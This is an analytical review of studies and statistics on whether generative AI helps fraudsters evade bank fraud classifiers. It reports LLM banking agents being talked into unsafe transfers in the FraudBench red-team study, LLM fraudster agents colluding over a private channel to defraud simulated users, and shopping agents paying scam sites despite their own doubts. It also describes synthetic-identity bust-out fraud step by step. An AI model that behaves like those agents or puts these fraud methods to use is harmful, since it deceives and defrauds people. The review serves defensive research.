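To deceive a classifier that uses aggregated features, the payments on a card have to form a believable sequence as well as look realistic individually. Bhavana Sajja tested this in *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* (April 2026) by training four generators on the IEEE-CIS online payments. CTGAN is a generative adversarial network, TVAE is a variational autoencoder, GaussianCopula models each column and its correlations with the others, and TabularARGN generates a record one field at a time.

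Sajja compared the generated fraud with the real fraud using a degradation ratio:

ratio = (distance between real and generated data) / (distance between two random halves of the real data)

The denominator is the noise floor, the difference that chance alone produces, so a perfect generator would score about 1. Averaged over five measures of timing, bursts and velocity, TVAE scored 24.4, CTGAN 32.2, TabularARGN 36.3 and GaussianCopula 39.0.

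These ratios are hard to interpret by themselves because the noise floor shrinks as the dataset grows. With four times as much data, the two halves would differ by about half as much, and the same generator would score about twice as high. Multiplying each ratio by its noise floor gives the difference in ordinary units.

| Feature of the fraudulent payments | Noise floor | Ratios | Real and generated data differ by |
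|---|---|---|---|
| Time between payments on a card | 2.7 hours | 26–31 | About 3 days |
| Correlation between one gap and the next | 0.0027 | 6–75 | 0.02–0.20 |
| Time from a card's first payment to its last | 2.3 days | 36–38 | 80–86 days |
| Payments per burst | 0.04 | 32–33 | About 1.3 payments |
| Share of cards that trigger a velocity rule | 1.1 points | 20–23 | 22–25 points |

Velocity rules flag unusual speed, such as more than three payments on a card within an hour. Most of these differences are large in practical terms, but the one in the second row is small: TVAE's ratio of 5.9 corresponds to a gap of less than 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1.

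The design of the benchmark makes much of this failure unavoidable. Sajja left the card identifier out of the training data because it had too many values for CTGAN to handle, so the generators couldn't learn which payments belonged together. Sajja then assigned the generated payments at random to made-up cards, so a weekend spree on one stolen card turns into payments scattered over months. Sajja considers this generous, since it at least gives each made-up card a realistic number of payments.

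A model that generates each row without reference to the others is limited in how well it can reproduce the timing of fraudulent payments. If n payment times are drawn independently and uniformly from a period, the correlation between neighbouring gaps is −1/n, because one long gap leaves less time for the rest. Thieves' payments come in bursts, where one short gap tends to follow another, so the real correlation is positive. Independent rows can also produce a positive correlation, contrary to Sajja's claim, if every card is busier in some weeks than in others, because the busy weeks will contain runs of short gaps.

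### Shared devices

Fraud rings often run many accounts from one phone or computer. Sajja measured the number of accounts per device in a second dataset of about 151,000 online purchases, each by a different user. Three of the generators had degradation ratios between 81.6 and 99.7 on this measure, and TabularARGN had a ratio of 17.2.

A model that generates rows independently assigns a device to each account without regard to the other accounts, so only chance could put 200 new accounts on one new phone. If a device appears in each row with probability p, the number of accounts on it, out of N, has a mean of Np and a variance no larger than Np. Sajja argues that such a model cannot reproduce fraud rings, because in real data the variance in accounts per device is far larger than the mean.

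The argument addresses only how the count for a single device varies between runs, whereas the real variance is between devices. A model that has learned that one phone accounts for 200 of the 151,000 purchases will give that phone to roughly 200 generated accounts, so it can reproduce the size of a ring it has seen but can't generate a new coordinated ring.

The results also suggest that the three generators made device sharing more common than it really is, whereas the paper describes most generated devices as belonging to a single account. The real data contain more than 137,000 devices, or at most 1.1 accounts per device. If every generated device had belonged to exactly one account, the ratio could only have been about 22, but the three generators had ratios above 80. They probably picked existing devices at random and chose some of them several times.

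### Why failing to copy fraud isn't the same as being caught

Companies build these generators to share data without exposing customers, and Sajja tested them for that purpose. The timing, burst and velocity measures compare generated fraud with real fraud, but a fraudster would want fraud that resembles genuine spending.

Some of the failures would help a fraudster. The rule against more than three payments in an hour fired much less often on CTGAN's fraud than on real fraud, a difference of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. A thief who paid at that slower pace would be harder to catch, but would also be limited in how much they could take. The benchmark tests classifiers trained on generated data, but not whether a classifier trained on real data would flag the generated transactions.

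Other generators also handle time much better. *Seq2Synth* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared eight designed for tables or sequences of related records. Two produce a customer's records one after another, so each record depends on the earlier ones. On sales data from a drugstore chain, where each shop has one record per day, these two scored at least 0.978 out of 1 for avoiding duplicate dates, and the other six scored 0.63 or less.

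The advantage was less clear on records from a Czech bank. REaLTabFormer, one of the sequential models, produced the most realistic timestamps, but a diffusion model that generates whole tables together better reproduced how accounts change over time.

The two sequential models also repeated many three-record sequences from the drugstore's real data. Kwon and colleagues measured this exposure at 82% and 73%, compared with at most 17% for the other models. This is a privacy problem for a company that wants to publish data. It wouldn't matter to a fraudster, but one who already has enough real histories to train such a model could copy them without training it.

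### Spending histories written by a language model

A language model can write a plausible payment history without any customer data. In *PersonaLedger* (Yuan, Farnan and colleagues, 2026), a project led by researchers at the bank Capital One, Llama-3.3-70B receives a description of an invented person, including their job, hobbies, income and credit limit. The model then plans that person's day and writes the resulting payments.

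The model tracked spending and recurring payments poorly when used alone. In one sample, it generated six visits to the same supermarket in nine days, totaling about $873. It also overpaid the card bill and omitted subscriptions from the next billing cycle.

The researchers therefore paired the model with a program that tracks the customer's cash, card balance and bills. Before each day, the program gives the model the date, the account's state and when the customer last bought groceries or fuel. If a proposed payment breaks a rule, the program sends the model a description of the problem and prompts it for a new plan. Together, they produced 30 million transactions for 23,000 people, covering about two years for each person.

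A criminal running real accounts would need little of this machinery, because the bank tracks the balance and declines payments the account can't cover. The criminal would mainly need believable choices of shops, times and amounts, which the language model supplies. The larger obstacle is that the payments have to be real, unlike those in a generated dataset. To build up two years of grocery purchases, the criminal has to buy the groceries or route the money through complicit merchants.

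It is also unclear whether a bank's classifier would classify these histories as normal, because Yuan and colleagues used no real customer records. They checked the histories against general facts, such as the peak in spending in middle age.

They ran one experiment on detection. To simulate a stolen card, they inserted one day of a generated customer's payments into another generated customer's history. They then trained neural networks to identify the inserted payments. The best AUC was 0.870 with one month of history. With three months, the best was 0.790, and four networks did barely better than chance.

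In the three-month results, a standard transformer found 22% of the intruder's payments, and about a third of the payments it flagged were the intruder's.

More history surprisingly made detection harder, even though it provides more information about the customer. The researchers attribute this to the inserted day being harder to isolate in a longer record. The networks may also have processed longer sequences poorly.

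The intruder here is like a thief who knows how people generally shop but hasn't seen this cardholder's history. The poor detection results suggest that such a thief could hide quite well. However, a thief earns very little by doing an ordinary day's shopping.

The networks also had few input features. These covered the merchant, the amount and whether the card was present, but not the device or location, and apparently not the time of each payment. The total variation bound on detection applies to a given set of features, so a bank with more information about each payment could do much better.

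### Callers who try to fool a banking agent

Language models can also carry out the deception that comes before a payment. Pai and Xian (2026) test this with *FraudBench*, a separate benchmark from the one of the same name by Zeng and colleagues. A language model acts as a customer-service agent at a fictional bank. It has 17 tools that let it verify a caller, change contact details, reset a PIN or transfer money, and it can consult 698 internal policy documents. Another language model, GPT-5.4 Nano, plays a fraudulent caller.

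The researchers wrote all 107 attacks by hand, so the calling model only delivers them and adjusts to the agent's replies. Ninety attacks cover ten types of fraud. The other 17 are chains, in which an early part of the conversation makes a later request unsafe. For example, a caller admits that the money in an account is someone else's payroll, then asks to move it between two accounts in the caller's own name, a transfer the bank would normally allow.

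| Banking agent | All attacks resisted | Money mules | Customers tricked into paying | Synthetic identities | Chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.5% | 1 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 9 of 17 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 57.9% | 2 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 8 of 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53.3% | 1 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 17 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 49.5% | 1 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 4 of 17 |

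All four agents did worst against money mules, people who pass stolen money through their own accounts. Together, the agents resisted only 5 of 36 money-mule attempts, compared with 25 of 36 attempts involving synthetic identities.

These results came from the easier of two conditions, in which the agent's search tool returned the relevant bank policies. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find the right policy itself, it resisted 51.0% of attacks instead of 64.5%. Better document search might be a useful defence, but each agent attempted each task only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

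An agent can fail this benchmark even if the caller gets no money, because to pass it must also recognise the warning sign, give the right reason if it refers the case to a human, and record what it did. GPT-5.4 Nano both played the caller and judged the transcripts, and the researchers warn that such a judge can miss an unsafe action. The tests included no honest customers, so they don't measure how often the agents would turn away genuine requests.

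A stronger caller might succeed more often. Pai and Xian avoided using heavily safety-trained models such as Claude Fable 5 as the caller because those models often refused to play a fraudster. The agents were not the strongest models available either.

The simulated bank has no fraud classifier, so the benchmark can't show whether one would have stopped the resulting payments. But an agent that gives a caller control of a customer's phone number could help corrupt a real bank's labels in the way described earlier.

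### Fraudsters that work together

*When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) simulates a social media platform with 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters, all of them language models. The fraudsters were told to persuade as many users as possible to transfer money, and could post, comment, send private messages and plan together in secret. Qwen-2.5-32B played the ordinary users in most experiments, and the researchers tried various models as the fraudsters.

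| Model playing the fraudsters | Users defrauded | Private conversations that ended in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 60.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without extended reasoning | 17% | 76.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11% | 45.8% |
| o4-mini | 6% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 11.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive in private, but DeepSeek-R1 defrauded more than twice as many users because it reached more of them. Its agents wrote 1,548 comments, compared with 193 for GPT-4o's, and this kept their posts near the top of the platform's recommendations. They also backed each other up, and 41% of the users they contacted privately heard from at least two of them. When the researchers removed the agents' private planning channel, the share of users defrauded fell from 41% to 17%.

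Long conversations worked much better than short ones. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 10.8% of conversations limited to five rounds and 60.2% of those limited to 40. Most models almost never refused to take part. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 0.3% of the time, and only Llama-3.1-405B refused often.

The researchers tried three defences against DeepSeek-V3's fraudsters.

| Defence | Users defrauded | Private conversations that ended in fraud |
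|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 45.8% |
| Warning labels on posts and messages | 10% | 50.0% |
| A monitor that bans suspicious accounts | 3% | 6.7% |
| All users warn one another | 2% | 12.5% |

The monitor was another copy of DeepSeek-V3, which read each account's public posts and comments and gave the account a risk score. It identified 74.5% of the fraudsters and banned no ordinary users. Warnings between users worked nearly as well when only half the users took part.

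Ren and colleagues interpret the rise from 45.8% to 50.0% as a sign that the fraudsters adapted to the warning labels, but the evidence is thin. With only 100 users, these percentages are probably based on a few dozen conversations at most. The share of users that DeepSeek-V3 defrauded without any defence also varied between 11% and 18% across the paper's tables, so the labels' apparent benefit could be partly chance too. The effects of the other two defences are too large to be explained by chance.

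The simulated victims are the main weakness of this experiment. When DeepSeek-V3 replaced Qwen-2.5-32B as the victim model, the share of victims defrauded by DeepSeek-V3 fell from 11% to 1%, so the results depend heavily on the choice of victim model. Nobody knows which model, if any, is as easy to deceive as real people. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the more capable ones tended to be more successful at fraud, so current models might defraud more victims.

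The experiment ends when a user agrees to transfer money, and no bank or classifier examines the transfer. If real customers behaved the same way, the fraud would bypass the classifier because they would be making the payments themselves. A classifier could still flag an unusual amount or a recipient that other victims had paid.

Other studies of scam conversations also do not test transaction fraud classifiers. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) simulated 18,648 dialogues in Chinese and English, with eight models taking turns as scammer and target. *Talking Like a Phisher* (2025) attacked classifiers that read transcripts of phone calls, using GPT-4o to rewrite scam calls to evade them for less than one cent each.

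### When the customer is an AI agent

Some customers now let AI agents shop and pay for them, which gives fraudsters another party to deceive. In *ScamWorld* (2026), agents browsed websites designed to defraud them. After raising a concern, the agents still went ahead in 328 of 1,433 cases involving a payment (23%), but in only 3 of 360 cases involving passwords, card details or access to wallets. A bank would see the resulting payments coming from the customer's authorised agent.

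Two benchmarks of agent payments do include detectors that examine transactions. For *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) generated payments by AI agents and added 20 kinds of fraud. They work at Gordon AI, which built the detectors. The detectors flagged 6.5% of honest sessions, about 200 times the false-positive rate of the European retail bank described earlier. Even so, they flagged eight of the 20 kinds of fraud no more often than honest sessions.

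The detectors caught 3% of the overcharging, in which fraudulent sellers charged between 15% and 70% more than the quoted price. Overcharging was hard to detect because 14.6% of honest purchases also exceeded the quote by more than 15%. Catching much more of it would have meant refusing roughly a fifth of legitimate traffic. Identity checks don't help, because the seller is who it claims to be and delivers what the agent ordered.

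The attacks in this benchmark do not adapt to the detectors, so the results show that some frauds are hard to distinguish from honest trade, but not how quickly a detector would lose accuracy once fraudsters responded to it. Each detection rate has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points because there were only about 30 examples of each kind of fraud.

*Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026) combined a fraud classifier with rules about what each agent may do. In a simulation of about 259,000 transactions, the system automatically approved 34.9% of the fraudulent ones. These tended to be small and made up 17% of the total value of the fraud.

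The system rejected every payment in which an agent exceeded its permissions, but approved 27.3% of payments from agents that an attacker had taken over. A hijacked agent still has valid credentials, so its behaviour is the main clue. In the same study, adding behavioural features to the basic transaction data raised the classifier's F1 score from 0.52 to 0.67, and then adding features specific to AI agents raised it to 0.69.

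## Case reports, official statistics and industry surveys

Outside simulations, evidence of how fraudsters have used generative models comes from banks' reports to regulators, news stories about individual thefts, interviews with merchants, and loss statistics. In nearly all documented cases, the generated material deceived a person or an identity check. None of these sources includes the score that a fraud classifier assigned to the resulting payment.

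### Building and cashing out a synthetic identity

Synthetic identity fraud is older than generative models. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Definition* (2021) covers fabricated organisations as well as people. The Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) describes the fraud in detail, and the example below follows that account.

Suppose a fraudster buys a child's Social Security number, which US lenders use to identify people. These numbers sell for as little as $1, and children rarely check their credit records. The fraudster attaches the number to an invented adult and applies for a credit card. The lender asks a credit bureau about the applicant, and the bureau has no file, so it creates one. The file remains even if the lender refuses the application, so the next lender finds some evidence that the applicant exists. The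 fraudster keeps applying until a lender approves a small credit line.

The fraudster builds a credit history by making small purchases and repaying them on time for months or even years. A faster method is "piggybacking", in which someone with good credit adds the invented person to their account as an authorised user. The invented person often acquires that account's credit history. Lenders see a reliable customer and raise the credit limit.

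The fraudster then "busts out", spending as much as possible with no intention of repaying. In the Federal Reserve's example, someone who has already used up a $20,000 credit limit sends a $20,000 payment from a fake bank account. The lender restores the credit before it discovers the payment is worthless. The fraudster spends another $20,000 and disappears with $40,000 in cash or goods. Some fraudsters also report that a thief stole the invented person's identity, so that the bank will reverse the charges and reopen the credit line.

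Generative models help most with the early steps. The Federal Reserve's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Increases Synthetic Identity Fraud Threats* explains that they can recombine stolen names, addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers into many identities, and produce matching payslips, utility bills and driving licences. Deepfakes (generated images, audio or video of people) can get an applicant through a live video check. The software can also learn from refusals. For example, if a lender turns down a 70-year-old with a brand-new credit file, the software can use a later birth year in the next application. The Federal Reserve describes these as things the technology can do and cites no case of any of them.

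The build-up still takes time and money, but not a prohibitive amount. If a fraudster buys $300 of goods a month on an account for 18 months and resells them at a 30% loss, building the identity costs 18 × $90 = $1,620. The consultancy Auriemma put the average unpaid balance per synthetic identity at $15,000 in 2016. At that balance, the fraudster would roughly break even if one identity in nine succeeded, before counting labour. Generative models lower the cost of labour, so they could make it worthwhile to run many more identities at once.

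Fraudsters could already work on a large scale without generative models. American Banker's *How Fed aims to help banks spot synthetic identity fraud* describes a pandemic-era case in which federal prosecutors in Florida charged two men with a conspiracy that allegedly used about 700 identities.

### Bad debt that was really fraud

A synthetic identity has no victim to report the fraud, so the lender has to recognise it. According to the Federal Reserve's 2019 paper, lenders often record a bust-out as an ordinary credit loss because the account looks like that of a customer who stopped paying. The collections team can't find anyone to pursue, and further investigation may cost more than it recovers.

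For a fraud classifier, this creates two problems in the training data. The purchases from the build-up period enter as genuine, which is defensible, since the fraudster paid for them. The purchases from the bust-out also enter as genuine, which is wrong. Let r(x) be the share of frauds with features x that the bank recognises as fraud. If the bank never mislabels a genuine payment, then

P(labelled fraud | x) = r(x) · P(fraud | x)

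r is high for stolen cards and low for synthetic identities, so the classifier can rank payments in the wrong order. If r were the same for all kinds of fraud, the scores would be too low but the ranking would still be correct. Suppose 5% of one kind of online purchase involves stolen cards, and the bank recognises 95% of those frauds. The fraud rate in the training data is then 4.75%. Suppose also that 30% of purchases that suddenly exhaust the credit limit on a well-run account are bust-outs, but the bank recognises only a tenth of them, so the rate in the data is 3%. A classifier trained on these labels ranks the first kind of purchase as riskier, although the second is six times as likely to be fraud.

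Collecting more data doesn't correct this error, and the bank's performance figures don't reveal it if they rely on the same labels. Losses could grow for years while the measured detection rate stays the same.

The Federal Reserve's *Data Strategy for Reporting Synthetic Identity Fraud* recommends checking during collections whether the borrower is a real person, and passing the answer to the fraud team. This would correct some labels, but only after a default. By then, the first purchases on an account that behaved well for 18 months would have been in the training data for at least that long. If the lender doesn't check, credit bureaus delete the record of the unpaid debt after seven years, and the fraudster can use the identity again.

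During the build-up, the fraud classifier has no fraudulent payment to catch, so the failure at that stage lies with the check at account opening. The bust-out produces unusual spending that a classifier could flag, but the Federal Reserve gives no figures on how often classifiers flag it.

A study by the company ID Analytics found that fraud models missed 85% to 95% of likely synthetic identities. This widely quoted figure doesn't measure how transaction classifiers perform, because the models screened applications, not payments, and their developers had built them to detect the theft of real people's identities.

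The credit bureau TransUnion found that lenders wrote off fewer than 30% of accounts that probably belonged to synthetic identities. The Federal Reserve infers that the holders of the rest were temporarily behaving like normal customers. But it also warns that recent immigrants and others with short credit histories can look synthetic, so some of these holders may have been normal customers.

### Forged documents at account opening

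The best official evidence on generated documents comes from banks' reports of suspicious activity to the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). In an alert, FinCEN (2024) wrote that reports of suspected deepfakes had increased since the beginning of 2023. Criminals had altered or generated images for driving licences and passports, sometimes combining them with stolen or invented personal details. Some opened accounts and used them to receive and launder money from other crimes, including card fraud and scams.

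FinCEN's alert gives no number of cases and no total loss. The banks only suspected that a generative model had produced the documents, and hearing about deepfakes may have made some banks more likely to suspect them. Later counts will have a similar problem. The alert asked banks to tag such reports with a special reference, so a rise in tagged reports would partly reflect more banks using the tag.

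The forged documents deceived the identity check, so this part of the fraud bypassed any transaction classifier. Some banks discovered the forgeries only after an account had raised suspicion in another way. FinCEN lists warning signs such as rapid payments from a new account, withdrawals immediately after deposits, many rejected payments, and similar accounts that seem to act together. Aggregated features capture patterns of this kind.

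The criminals behind those accounts evidently didn't imitate ordinary households very carefully. Others may, but an account that behaved normally would have been less likely to prompt a second check of its documents.

### Cloned voices and faked video calls

Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues describe two well-known thefts in *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (2026), an article published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. In one, which became public in February 2024, fraudsters used fake faces and voices to pose as senior executives on a video call with an employee of an engineering firm in Hong Kong, who then sent them money. The article gives the loss as 25 million Hong Kong dollars, or $3.2 million, but the CNN headline it cites put the loss at $25 million, so the article's figure seems to be in the wrong currency.

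The other case, which Forbes reported in October 2021, took place in the United Arab Emirates. Fraudsters cloned a company director's voice and persuaded a bank manager, who had spoken to the director before, to approve transfers of $35 million. This happened before most people had access to capable generative models.

Both cases are examples of bypass. An authorised person made or approved the payments, and neither account mentions a fraud classifier. A classifier might still have flagged a large transfer to a new recipient. In the second case, though, the fraudsters deceived the bank manager, whose approval might have overridden an alert.

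Jagtiani and colleagues argue that banks' main weakness is now slow response rather than inaccurate models, because deepfake frauds can finish in under 90 minutes. That may be true of some attacks, but two spectacular thefts can't establish it for fraud in general. They also cite a survey in which the share of organisations recovering at least 75% of their stolen money fell from 41% in 2023 to 22% in 2024. They attribute the fall to the speed of AI-driven attacks, but faster payment systems could also have caused it, and they present no evidence to distinguish the two explanations.

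### Photographs of damage that never happened

Refund fraud takes place after the payment. A customer buys something, falsely claims that it arrived damaged, and gets the money back while keeping the product. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (Zhang, He and colleagues, June 2026) reports interviews with 29 people who had dealt with such claims. Seventeen had worked for merchants and 13 for shopping platforms, with one person counted in both groups. The interviews lasted 48 minutes on average, and the researchers grouped the answers by theme.

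Participants described generated pictures of mould on durians, cracks along the edges of shoes, and a plastic phone case snapped in two. One merchant found that a customer had used the same altered photograph to claim compensation from four shops. Others reported forged chat records in which a merchant appeared to agree to a refund.

Many platforms let customers keep low-value or perishable goods after a refund, which makes these claims hard to check. A platform worker said claims of up to 20 yuan (about $3) were usually approved automatically. Another said two pictures could be enough for an automatic refund. For larger claims, merchants asked for extra angles or a video, which were harder to fake with generators, but customers often refused. Merchants also had little reason to contest claims. One who made about one yuan of profit on each order of fruit said reporting a customer would cost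 far more in labour. Twelve of the 17 merchants complained about the cost of producing evidence, and 11 worried about bad reviews or penalties from the platform.

The transaction classifier played no part in these frauds because the buyers paid with their own money and aimed their deception at the people and chatbots handling the dispute. Chinese shoppers mostly pay the platform directly by bank debit or mobile wallet, so disputes usually stay with the platform instead of reaching a card issuer.

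Elsewhere, a customer can take the same photograph to their bank and ask it to reverse a card payment. This would corrupt the labels only if the bank treated every dispute as fraud. A bank that records the reason for each dispute can separate complaints about damaged goods from claims that someone else made the payment.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews can't show how common the practice is, and they didn't speak to any fraudsters. Participants had no reliable way to tell which pictures were generated, and several admitted that they often couldn't, so they may have mistaken some ordinary photographs for generated ones and vice versa. Participants also described customers who tore clothes or broke mirrors before photographing them, which requires no generative model.

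### Payments that thieves make and payments that victims make

Britain's statistics separate unauthorised fraud from authorised push payment (APP) fraud. Regulation Tomorrow's *Government publishes call for evidence in relation to unauthorised fraud* (2026) gives the government's distinction. In unauthorised fraud, a criminal uses an account or card without the owner's knowledge or consent. In APP fraud, the criminal deceives the owner into sending the money. Banks build fraud classifiers mainly to catch unauthorised fraud. APP fraud bypasses these classifiers most directly, because the owner makes the payment.

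UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, publishes both series. The table combines half-year figures from The Paypers and from Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). The 2025 figures are calculated from the percentage changes reported for 2026.

| First half of | Unauthorised fraud | Authorised fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | £358m | £214m |
| 2025 | about £351m | about £259m |
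| 2026 | £343.5m | £316m |

Over two years, unauthorised losses fell by about 4%, while authorised losses rose by almost half. If generative models were making fraud classifiers much worse, the damage should appear in the unauthorised losses.

Card fraud figures over a longer period support the same conclusion. Business Quarter's *UK card fraud losses rise to £594.9m* (2026) gives losses on British cards as £620.6 million in 2019, £592.5 million in 2024 and £594.9 million in 2025. Losses in both recent years were below the pre-pandemic figure, even without adjusting for inflation.

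Losses reflect how much fraudsters attempt as well as how much banks stop. UK Finance also publishes the value of unauthorised fraud that banks prevented, which allows a rough calculation of the share stopped:

prevented / (prevented + lost)

This share was 67% in the first half of 2024, when banks prevented £710.9 million of fraud. For the first half of 2025, UK Finance reported £870 million prevented, which gives 71%. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts the share at 70% for 2025 as a whole.

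This share is the nearest thing in the official statistics to a national detection rate, and it has not fallen. But it covers every defence, including passwords and hand-written rules, and banks can't be certain that each payment they blocked was fraudulent. It could also rise without better classifiers. If cheap automation led criminals to make many more crude attempts, banks would stop most of them and the share would go up, even if skilled fraudsters were succeeding more often.

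Case numbers are less reassuring for 2025. According to UK Finance (2026), cases of remote purchase fraud, in which criminals use stolen card details online, rose by 13% to 3.2 million, while losses rose by only 3%. The average loss fell from about £146 to £132. Banks may have blocked stolen cards sooner, or thieves may have kept payments small to avoid attention. Deliberately small payments would fit targeted evasion, but the trend didn't last. In the first half of 2026, unauthorised cases fell by 17% and the average unauthorised loss rose from roughly £177 to £209.

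Another explanation for the earlier rise in cases, from UK Finance, is that criminals were tricking people into revealing one-time passcodes, then using these to add the victims' cards to digital wallets on their own phones. The government describes unauthorised fraud as happening without the victim doing anything to enable it, which doesn't fit cases where the victim reads out a passcode. Some fraud counted as unauthorised therefore began with the same kind of deception as an authorised scam. A classifier could still catch it, because the payments come from a new device.

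### Did anything change after 2022?

Neither series has a clear break soon after ChatGPT became available in November 2022, which would have suggested that generative models were having an effect. Total British losses were £1.17 billion in both 2023 and 2024, as Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* reports, and the number of authorised fraud cases fell by 20% in 2024. Total losses in 2025 were £1.28 billion, the highest since a peak in 2021, according to nocash.ro's *Fraud remains a national security threat as criminals steal almost £1.3 billion* (2026), a repost of commentary by UK Finance. The 2021 peak came before generative models were widely available.

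Authorised fraud losses grew quickly in 2025, but comparing them with the 2024 figure first published overstates the growth. UK Finance described the 2025 fraud total of £1.28 billion as a 4% rise, which implies a 2024 total of about £1.23 billion instead of the £1.17 billion first published. Authorised losses were about £576 million in 2025, an apparent rise of 28% from the just over £450 million first reported for 2024. If the whole revision of roughly £60 million was to authorised losses, the actual rise was about 13%.

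Losses from impersonation scams, fake invoices and "CEO fraud", in which someone poses as a company's boss, fell to record lows in 2025, although these are the scams that cloned voices and faked video calls ought to help with. Losses from romance, investment and purchase scams reached record highs. Language models could help with those by writing messages and keeping up long conversations, but UK Finance doesn't record whether a scammer used one.

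Several other things changed at about the same time. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of authorised fraud, which gives people a stronger reason to report it. Better protection of cards and accounts may also have pushed criminals towards persuading customers to make the payments themselves. Some of the growth in fraud may reflect growth in payments. In feedback that the standards body Open Banking (2026) calls anecdotal, banks said that fraud on its system was broadly keeping pace with payment volumes, and that it was becoming more sophisticated without changing fundamentally.

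Muncaster (2026), in *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High*, reports that organisations filed over 220,000 cases with Britain's National Fraud Database between January and June 2026, a record for the first half of a year. Account takeover and identity fraud drove the increase. Yet losses from identity fraud on cards fell by 12% in 2025, to £54 million. These figures don't contradict each other, because one counts cases and the other money, and they cover different years. FICO's *UK Demonstrates Resilience in the Face of Relentless Social Engineering Tactics* attributes the fall in losses to better prevention, despite more convincing synthetic identities. FICO sells fraud detection to banks, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

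Other countries' statistics are harder to use for this purpose. The EBA and ECB figures given earlier cover a single year, so they can't be used to measure change. Consumers reported $12.5 billion in losses to the US Federal Trade Commission for 2024. That total covers frauds across many payment methods, including some that no bank's classifier scored, and it depends on how many victims report their losses.

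None of this rules out damage to classifiers. British banks retrain and replace their models, so stable losses could mean that fraudsters improved and banks kept up. The shadow-model test described earlier could show whether that happened. Bust-outs that lenders record as bad debt don't appear in fraud statistics.

### Do fraudsters simulate normal behaviour?

The Federal Reserve's *What Is Real?*, a 2026 article on synthetic identities, makes the strongest claim about classifiers. It describes criminals who program AI tools to mimic normal spending, with suitable times, merchants and amounts. The tools then "continually analyze which behaviors trigger fraud alerts" and adjust the payments to evade them. If the description is accurate, both mimicry and targeted evasion are already happening.

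The article cites no case, data or reference for this passage. It belongs to a set of materials that the Federal Reserve based on interviews with industry experts, public research and its staff's knowledge. An expert may have seen such a system at work, but the article doesn't say so. The article also says that the adjustments weaken "traditional rule-based controls". These are easier to evade than a classifier because fraudsters can find a fixed limit on amounts or frequency by trial and error.

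The Federal Reserve's *Transforming Fraud Detection with Generative AI* similarly claims, also without a source, that advanced schemes can "simulate normal transaction behavior" and get past risk-scoring models. The Federal Reserve's financial services arm published the same passage in July 2026, so the three articles contain only two distinct claims, both unsupported and from one institution.

*What Is Real?* cites a report for its claim that synthetic identity fraud increased eight-fold in 2025. The figure matches one from LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2026), which sells identity checks. Its *Synthetic Identity Fraud Risk* reports that synthetic identities rose from 1.4% to 11% of the fraud reported on the company's network. The eight-fold rise is therefore in a share of reported fraud, and it depends on how the company's clients label their cases. If clients began to recognise synthetic identities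 among cases they used to call bad debt or ordinary identity theft, the share would rise even if the crime itself had not changed. The share was also far higher in Latin America, at 48.3%, so a few large clients there could have influenced the global figure.

The dollar estimates are just as uncertain. The Boston Fed's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025) says that losses passed $35 billion in 2023, a figure from FiVerity, an anti-fraud company. Auriemma's estimate for US lenders in 2016 was $6 billion. Part of the apparent increase may come from differing definitions, which the Federal Reserve warned in 2019 make the problem hard to measure. FiVerity also puts the average bust-out at $90,000, six times Auriemma's figure for the average unpaid balance.

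Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) argues that stronger security is pushing criminals to persuade real customers to pay. This tactic bypasses security rather than simulating customer behaviour. Visa identified nearly $1 billion in scam activity between July and December 2025.

Visa's figures on technical attacks mostly show improvement. Compared with the same months of 2024, fraud involving device tokens, the substitute card numbers stored on phones, fell by 9.6%. Losses from enumeration, in which software tries many combinations of card details, fell by 16%, although Visa blocked 13% more such attacks. Enumeration is a simple form of learning from declined payments, so this is some evidence that a large network can resist automated trial and error. The figures aren't evidence about subtler attacks on risk scores. Visa also has a commercial interest in showing that its defences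 work.

Visa also claims that AI lets criminals adapt faster. Michael Jabbara, a senior vice president, says in Visa's press release that fraud which once required deep technical skill now needs only a prompt. Neither document measures this, and American Banker's *Visa sounds the alarm on AI fraud* notes that Visa didn't separate out losses related to AI. In the same article, Jim Mortensen of the advisory firm Datos Insights makes a much stronger claim, that AI agents can "perfectly mimic legitimate user sessions", but he offers no example. The firm also found that 89% of financial institutions believed deepfakes and generative AI were making payment scams worse. That figure measures industry opinion, and many respondents may have formed their views from articles like these.

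Even vendors with an interest in the threat sometimes describe fraud methods other than evading classifiers. In a foreword to UK Finance's annual report, the security companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin report that scam attempts rose by 62% in 2025 across nine British institutions, while attacks using malware or remote access declined. They mention deepfakes and synthetic identities at account opening, and criminals who manipulate customers, but not generated spending histories.

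Zhang and colleagues' study comes closest to a field report of simulated behaviour. They write that professional groups use generative models to fabricate "human-like behavioral histories" for the shopping accounts they use to collect discounts and subsidies, so that software looking for robotic patterns won't notice them. Most of the study's findings come with a quotation or a participant number, but this one has neither. The claim also concerns shopping platforms' checks on shoppers, not a bank's checks on payments.

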